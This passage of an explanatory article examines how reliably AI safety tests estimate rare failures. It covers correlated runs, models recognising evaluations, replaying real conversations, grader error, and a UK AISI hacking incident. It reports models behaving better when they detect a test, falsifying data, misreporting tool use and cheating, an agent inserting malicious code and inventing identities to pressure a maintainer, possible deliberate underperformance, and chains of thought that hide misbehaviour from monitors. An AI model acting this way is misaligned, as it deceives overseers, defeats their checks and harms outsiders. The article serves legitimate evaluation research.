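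Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of this kind in 2024. In a task with four stages, two early Gemini models each failed all ten unaided attempts at every stage. Phuong and colleagues calculated that the chance of completing the whole task in a single run was below 1 in 2,700, but they made no claim about an agent that keeps trying.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts such a record could support with 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the task was at most 1%. They counted each try at a single stage as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record is enough to certify 169 attempts, or 185 with a proof that relies on a computer search. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record is enough to certify only 10.

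To see where the difference comes from, suppose the agent has the same chance of success at every stage. After 40 failures in a row, the upper limit on that chance at 97.5% confidence is 8.8%, the rate at which 40 straight failures would happen 2.5% of the time. An agent that must start again after each failure needs four successes in a row. At 8.8% per stage, the probability of that from any given starting point is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 17,000. Such a run could start at 166 places in 169 attempts, so the total risk is just under 1%.

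An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures in between. At 8.8% per attempt, its chance of getting them is about 0.8% in 10 attempts, 1.2% in 11, and above 99.9% in 169. An agent whose record looks reassuring when it can't keep its progress could therefore be almost certain to succeed when it can.

The amount of testing needed differs just as sharply. To have the same confidence that an agent with a million attempts has no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-stage task, a developer would need about 1,200 clean results if every failure erased the agent's progress, but about 16 million if the agent kept its progress. Anyone interpreting a clean record therefore first needs to know whether the agent will be able to keep its progress.

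### When runs share a hidden cause

These calculations multiply the probabilities for separate stages, which is safe only if success at one stage does not make success at the next more likely than the tests suggest. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which it does. A task has two stages, and the agent keeps its progress. A hidden factor is fixed at the start of each campaign of attempts. With probability r, it makes every attempt in that campaign succeed, and otherwise it makes every attempt fail.

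If r is 1%, an evaluator who tests each stage from fresh starts will measure a 1% success rate at both. Multiplying these rates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing both stages. The true chance is 1 in 100, because an agent that passes the first stage is certain to pass the second. With four stages, the evaluator would predict 1 in 100 million, but the true chance would still be 1 in 100. The hidden factor might be a password that someone left on the computer, or an early choice by the agent that affects everything it does afterwards.

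Testing a patient twice has the same weakness when both risk tools rely on the same old convictions. For agents, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues require the chance of success at each stage to stay below the limit after every possible history, including everything the agent has learned or stored. A low average success rate at each stage is not enough. Without a condition like this, they note, testing the parts of a system separately can be no better than testing the whole. In that case, the 40 clean results would limit the chance of completing the task in one run to about 9%, instead of 1 in 17,000.

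A hidden cause can also make the 3 ÷ n rule misleading. Suppose a model consults a website that is faulty on one day in 100. The model fails in 1% of uses on those days and never fails on other days, so its average failure rate is 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who does three million runs on a single day has a 99% chance of seeing no failures. The rule would then put the failure rate at no more than one in a million, which is 100 times too low. The three million runs count as only one observation of the website because they all happened on the same day.

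Multiplying the average rate by the number of uses still gives the right expected number of failures over a long period, but the failures would happen close together. At 10 million uses a day, the model would not fail for months and then would fail 100,000 times in a day, which could do far more damage than the same number of failures spread out.

More runs of the same kind would not reveal either problem. The evaluator would have to repeat the test on many different days to find the faulty website, and could find the hidden factor in the four-stage task by letting the agent attempt the whole task. About ten of 1,000 complete attempts would succeed, whereas multiplying the success rates of the stages had predicted almost none.

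## Do rates measured in AI tests hold in deployment?

Running a test more times gives a more precise failure rate for that test, but the rate in deployment, when people use the model for real work, may be very different. If a model fails in 1 of 100,000 test runs and 1 of 1,000 real uses, ten million more test runs will still give an estimate near 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times lower than the rate in deployment.

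Failure rates can differ between tests and deployment. Evaluators often pick requests that earlier models handled badly, which can make a new model look worse than it will be in ordinary use. They may replace the internet or a company's files with imitations so that mistakes harm nobody, but an imitation can lack whatever would have caused a failure. The model may also recognise the test and behave better, much as a patient may behave well on a ward because staff are watching.

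### Can models recognise a test?

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two measures of it. Prompted awareness is how well a model can tell tests from real use when asked. Unprompted awareness is how often a model mentions being tested without being asked, either in its answer or in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

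OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always recognizes standard tests when asked. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had the model read transcripts of its own work and say whether each came from a test or from real use. For every kind of standard test, it labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py.

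Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of 1,000 conversations that it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests and misclassifies 5.4% of real conversations as tests, it will misbehave in 1 of 100,000 test runs but about 1 of 1,060 real conversations. The test will understate the real rate about 95-fold.

That is an extreme case, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. GPT-5.2 mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 26.8% of runs on a set of 15 tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Most of the mentions in the test runs came from one test about sabotaging safety evaluations, and eight of the tests produced none.

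Models' unprompted awareness of being tested seems to be rising. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found it in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, and 27.7% from the earlier GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found a rise in an older model, o3, during training that was meant only to improve its abilities and included no alignment tasks. The share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

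A model may recognise a test without saying so, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions. Researchers can look for this unspoken awareness with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal signals. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7. This shows that the models contain information distinguishing the two kinds of prompt, but it does not show that they use it.

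### Does recognition change what models do?

Evidence is mixed on whether models' remarks about being tested affect their behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cite experiments in which o3's remarks about tests influenced how often it misbehaved. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of models with public weights in which adding or removing such remarks had at most a small effect on their answers. It also cites evidence that models may behave more safely because their training taught them about evaluations, even when they never mention one. If so, deleting the remarks would not remove this effect. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests that detecting a test and acting on the detection can vary partly independently.

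Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it would in deployment. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it has detected that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that real rates are higher than test rates and add a safety margin.

Even a large sample of test runs may not be good evidence of a model's alignment. In Apollo's simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. The gap is too wide to be due to chance, but Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often mentioned being in a test and Apollo had only three days to examine it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined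 to give any alignment assessment for this reason.

### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI published deployment simulation, a method that makes a test resemble deployment by building it from real conversations. Williams and colleagues describe it in detail. They take a sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next reply. Another model, the grader, labels the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast for deployment. After release, the same grader labels real replies so that the researchers can check the forecast.

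The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the results of a web search. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered one set of forecasts before the model's release in March, then improved the simulation and registered a second set in April, the day before anyone on the team inspected the results. The forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective.

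The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in seven. Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4, the release with frozen forecasts, but the simulation got all four right.

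Predicting the rates themselves was harder. The table shows five of the 20 behaviours, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
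| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was nearly exact, even though the rate had tripled. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser to do sums while presenting the result as a search. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, and the forecast was 21 times too low.

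Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Its poor forecast for fabricated facts was enough to cancel out the gain from its forecast for lying about tools. The simulation came closer to the observed rate than the no-change assumption did for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to foresee these large changes, but they don't know in advance which behaviours will change.

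The simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates of disallowed content better than the usual test did (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this does not count as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. If the simulation were faithful, the rates should have matched those in deployment, but for the worst forecasts they did not. Without errors of this kind, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from that serving users, and say they have since fixed this.

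### What ordinary traffic leaves out

Replayed conversations are much harder to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of them as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations. The method is less convincing for agents, which may use tools hundreds of times in one task. OpenAI cannot risk an unreleased model damaging live systems, so another model imitates the tools' responses. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. A mix of models had carried out the original tasks, so the imitated responses may not explain the whole difference.

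Researchers also cannot tell from past conversations what users will ask of a more capable model. Outside researchers have no access to private traffic. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. Estimates from the public data may still be accurate enough for an outsider to notice a large problem.

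Tests that simulate deployment still can't measure the rates of very rare acts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a model does something catastrophic in 1 of every 10 million messages, a replay of one million messages has a 90% chance of missing it. At ChatGPT's volume, the model would still do it about 250 times a day.

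Williams and colleagues found no new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, and took this to rule out any new kind more common than about 3 in 100,000. Their conclusion assumes that their automated search detects anything that occurs at least ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is that the search would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1.

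### False positives from the grader

Evaluators can't read a million replies themselves, so they rely on graders, which make mistakes. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of 100,000 replies, and a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In a million replies, the grader flags nine of the ten that misbehave and about 1,000 harmless ones, so its PPV is 9 in 1,009, or about 0.9%. Using the share of flagged replies as the rate of misbehaviour would overstate that rate about 100-fold.

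If the evaluator knows the grader's error rates, a formula that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 corrects the estimate:

true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The share of replies flagged equals the sensitivity times the true rate, plus the false-positive rate times the share of harmless replies. Solving for the true rate gives the formula. In the example, the grader flags 100.9 of every 100,000 replies. Subtracting the 100 flags expected if every reply were harmless leaves 0.9. Dividing that by 0.899, the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, gives the true rate of 1 in 100,000.

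For behaviour this rare, the correction requires knowing the false-positive rate with implausible precision. If the evaluator assumes it is 0.1% but it is actually 0.11%, the corrected estimate is 12 in 100,000, which is 12 times the behaviour's true rate. If it is actually 0.09%, the estimate is negative. To measure the false-positive rate to within 1 in 100,000, researchers would have to check the grader's verdicts on about 38 million harmless replies. Even then, chance could add or remove 60 false positives in a sample of a million, far more than the nine genuine cases.

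The correction works well for common behaviour. If the model misbehaves in 1% of replies, the same mistake about the false-positive rate changes the estimate only from 1% to 1.01%. The correction also requires the grader's error rates to be the same in the new sample as in the sample used to check the grader.

Flag counts can misstate the difference between two models if the monitor catches a larger share of one model's serious actions. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 serious actions by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor relied on each model's chain of thought, and OpenAI reports that Astra's contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than Sol's. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious actions but only 42% of Astra's, and there were no false positives, each model would have committed about 81. OpenAI has not published the monitor's sensitivity for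 each model in this comparison, so the true difference could be smaller or larger than the difference in flags.

Agreement between a forecast and the observed rate doesn't prove the grader is right, either. Williams and colleagues used the same grader before and after release, so a harmless phrase that it wrongly flagged would raise both figures. But their graders must be far more specific than the one in the example, at least for rare categories. One flagged only 4.6 replies per 100,000 for extremist content, so its false-positive rate cannot have been much above 0.005%.

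A better remedy is for people to read the flagged replies. In the example, reading all 1,009 would reveal the nine genuine cases, if the readers can tell them apart from the false positives. Schoen and Nitishinskaya did this for conversations in which a model reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it, and confirmed such reasoning in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. A false positive here wastes only a few minutes of reading. But reading the flagged replies cannot reveal cases the grader missed, such as the tenth genuine case in the example, which is among the 999,000 unflagged replies.

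OpenAI's monitor also has a top severity level for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Outside artificial tests, every flag at this level so far has been a false positive. This could mean that such plans are extremely rare or absent, or that the monitor cannot recognise them.

### Serious acts that are not rare

Serious misbehaviour that is rare in ordinary traffic can be more common in other settings. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs (8%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet.

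In the worst sequence, which involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs, which was 21% of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, out of 35 runs (3%), and the other five models had none in 44 runs. These percentages are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

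The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not say how they could use the internet. Still, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI reported in July that every model it had tested for hacking ability sometimes tried to cheat, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs.

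Clearer instructions can greatly change how often a model attacks, so a rate measured under one set of instructions is not the model's general rate. AISI later built a fully simulated version of the situation and tested GPT-6 Astra in it. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

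To estimate an overall rate, an evaluator can multiply the rate under particular conditions by how often those conditions occur. If conditions like AISI's arose in one of every million tasks, and agents took unsanctioned action in 8% of those, the overall rate would be about 1 in 12 million. Replaying a million ordinary tasks would probably reveal no unsanctioned action, whereas 35 independent runs under the dangerous conditions would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one. However, it is hard to know which conditions are dangerous and how often they will arise.

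AISI also cannot say when the agents understood that their actions were real. In the later simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake and was sometimes right. If it attacks only targets it correctly identifies as fake, the test is weak evidence about real attacks. But in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

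Realistic tests can therefore be dangerous. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, but its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing has resumed with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. Those changes protect outsiders, but some may also make a test easier for the AI to recognise.

### Does the model have a hidden disposition?

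A developer may want to know whether a model has a hidden disposition, meaning a lasting tendency to do harm that appears only in circumstances the tests have not created. For example, a model might sabotage work only when it is confident that nobody is monitoring it. A developer looking for such a disposition faces much of the same problem as psychiatrists. Ten million runs provide ten million observations of behaviour, but they all come from one model, which either has the disposition or does not.

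Suppose an audit detects 80% of models with a hidden disposition and correctly clears 80% of those without one. The conclusion a developer should draw from the result depends on the base rate, the share of comparable models that have such a disposition.

| Assumed base rate | Chance of a hidden disposition after a positive audit | After a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 31% | 3% |
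| 50% | 80% | 20% |

Nobody knows which row applies to AI models. Researchers could estimate the base rate of violence by following thousands of released prisoners, but only a few dozen advanced models exist. Many of them share training methods and data, so they are not independent examples, and nobody can say for certain which of them had a hidden disposition. Two experts who assume different rows could therefore accept the same audit result and still disagree about whether the model is probably safe.

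Evaluation awareness can lower an audit's sensitivity to the models it is meant to detect. If models with a hidden harmful disposition usually recognised the audit and behaved well, it might flag only 20% of them. It would also flag 20% of harmless models, so neither a positive nor a clean result would change the odds that a model has the disposition.

Researchers can measure an audit's accuracy by training models to have hidden objectives and checking whether auditors find them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes several such models, which the field calls model organisms. These models give auditors known cases to practise on, which psychiatrists trying to predict killings lack. But they can't be used to estimate the base rate of hidden objectives, because researchers decide how many to make. An audit that catches planted objectives may also miss one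 that develops during ordinary training.

An evaluator can also change one circumstance and run the same model again, which a parole board cannot do with a prisoner. Schoen and Nitishinskaya told a model in one version of a test that a high score would block its deployment, and in another that a low score would. The model reasoned more about being tested as training went on, but only in the version where a high score would block deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Comparisons like this can reveal a disposition that a single average would hide, but only if the evaluator thinks of the right circumstance to change.

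Even a large improvement in behaviour can be hard to interpret. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra's smaller number of serious flags is consistent with training that suppresses particular bad behaviours without changing the underlying disposition. As evidence, it says less serious flags were almost as common as before, but OpenAI's figures show a fall from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%. This error weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because suppression could reduce both kinds of flag.

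The same uncertainty affects o3. In a test where the model could falsify records to avoid a penalty, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% of runs late in its abilities training to 0.7% in the released version, and its written reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that the model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons or to stop writing down its reasoning about being watched. They are still working on a way to distinguish these explanations.
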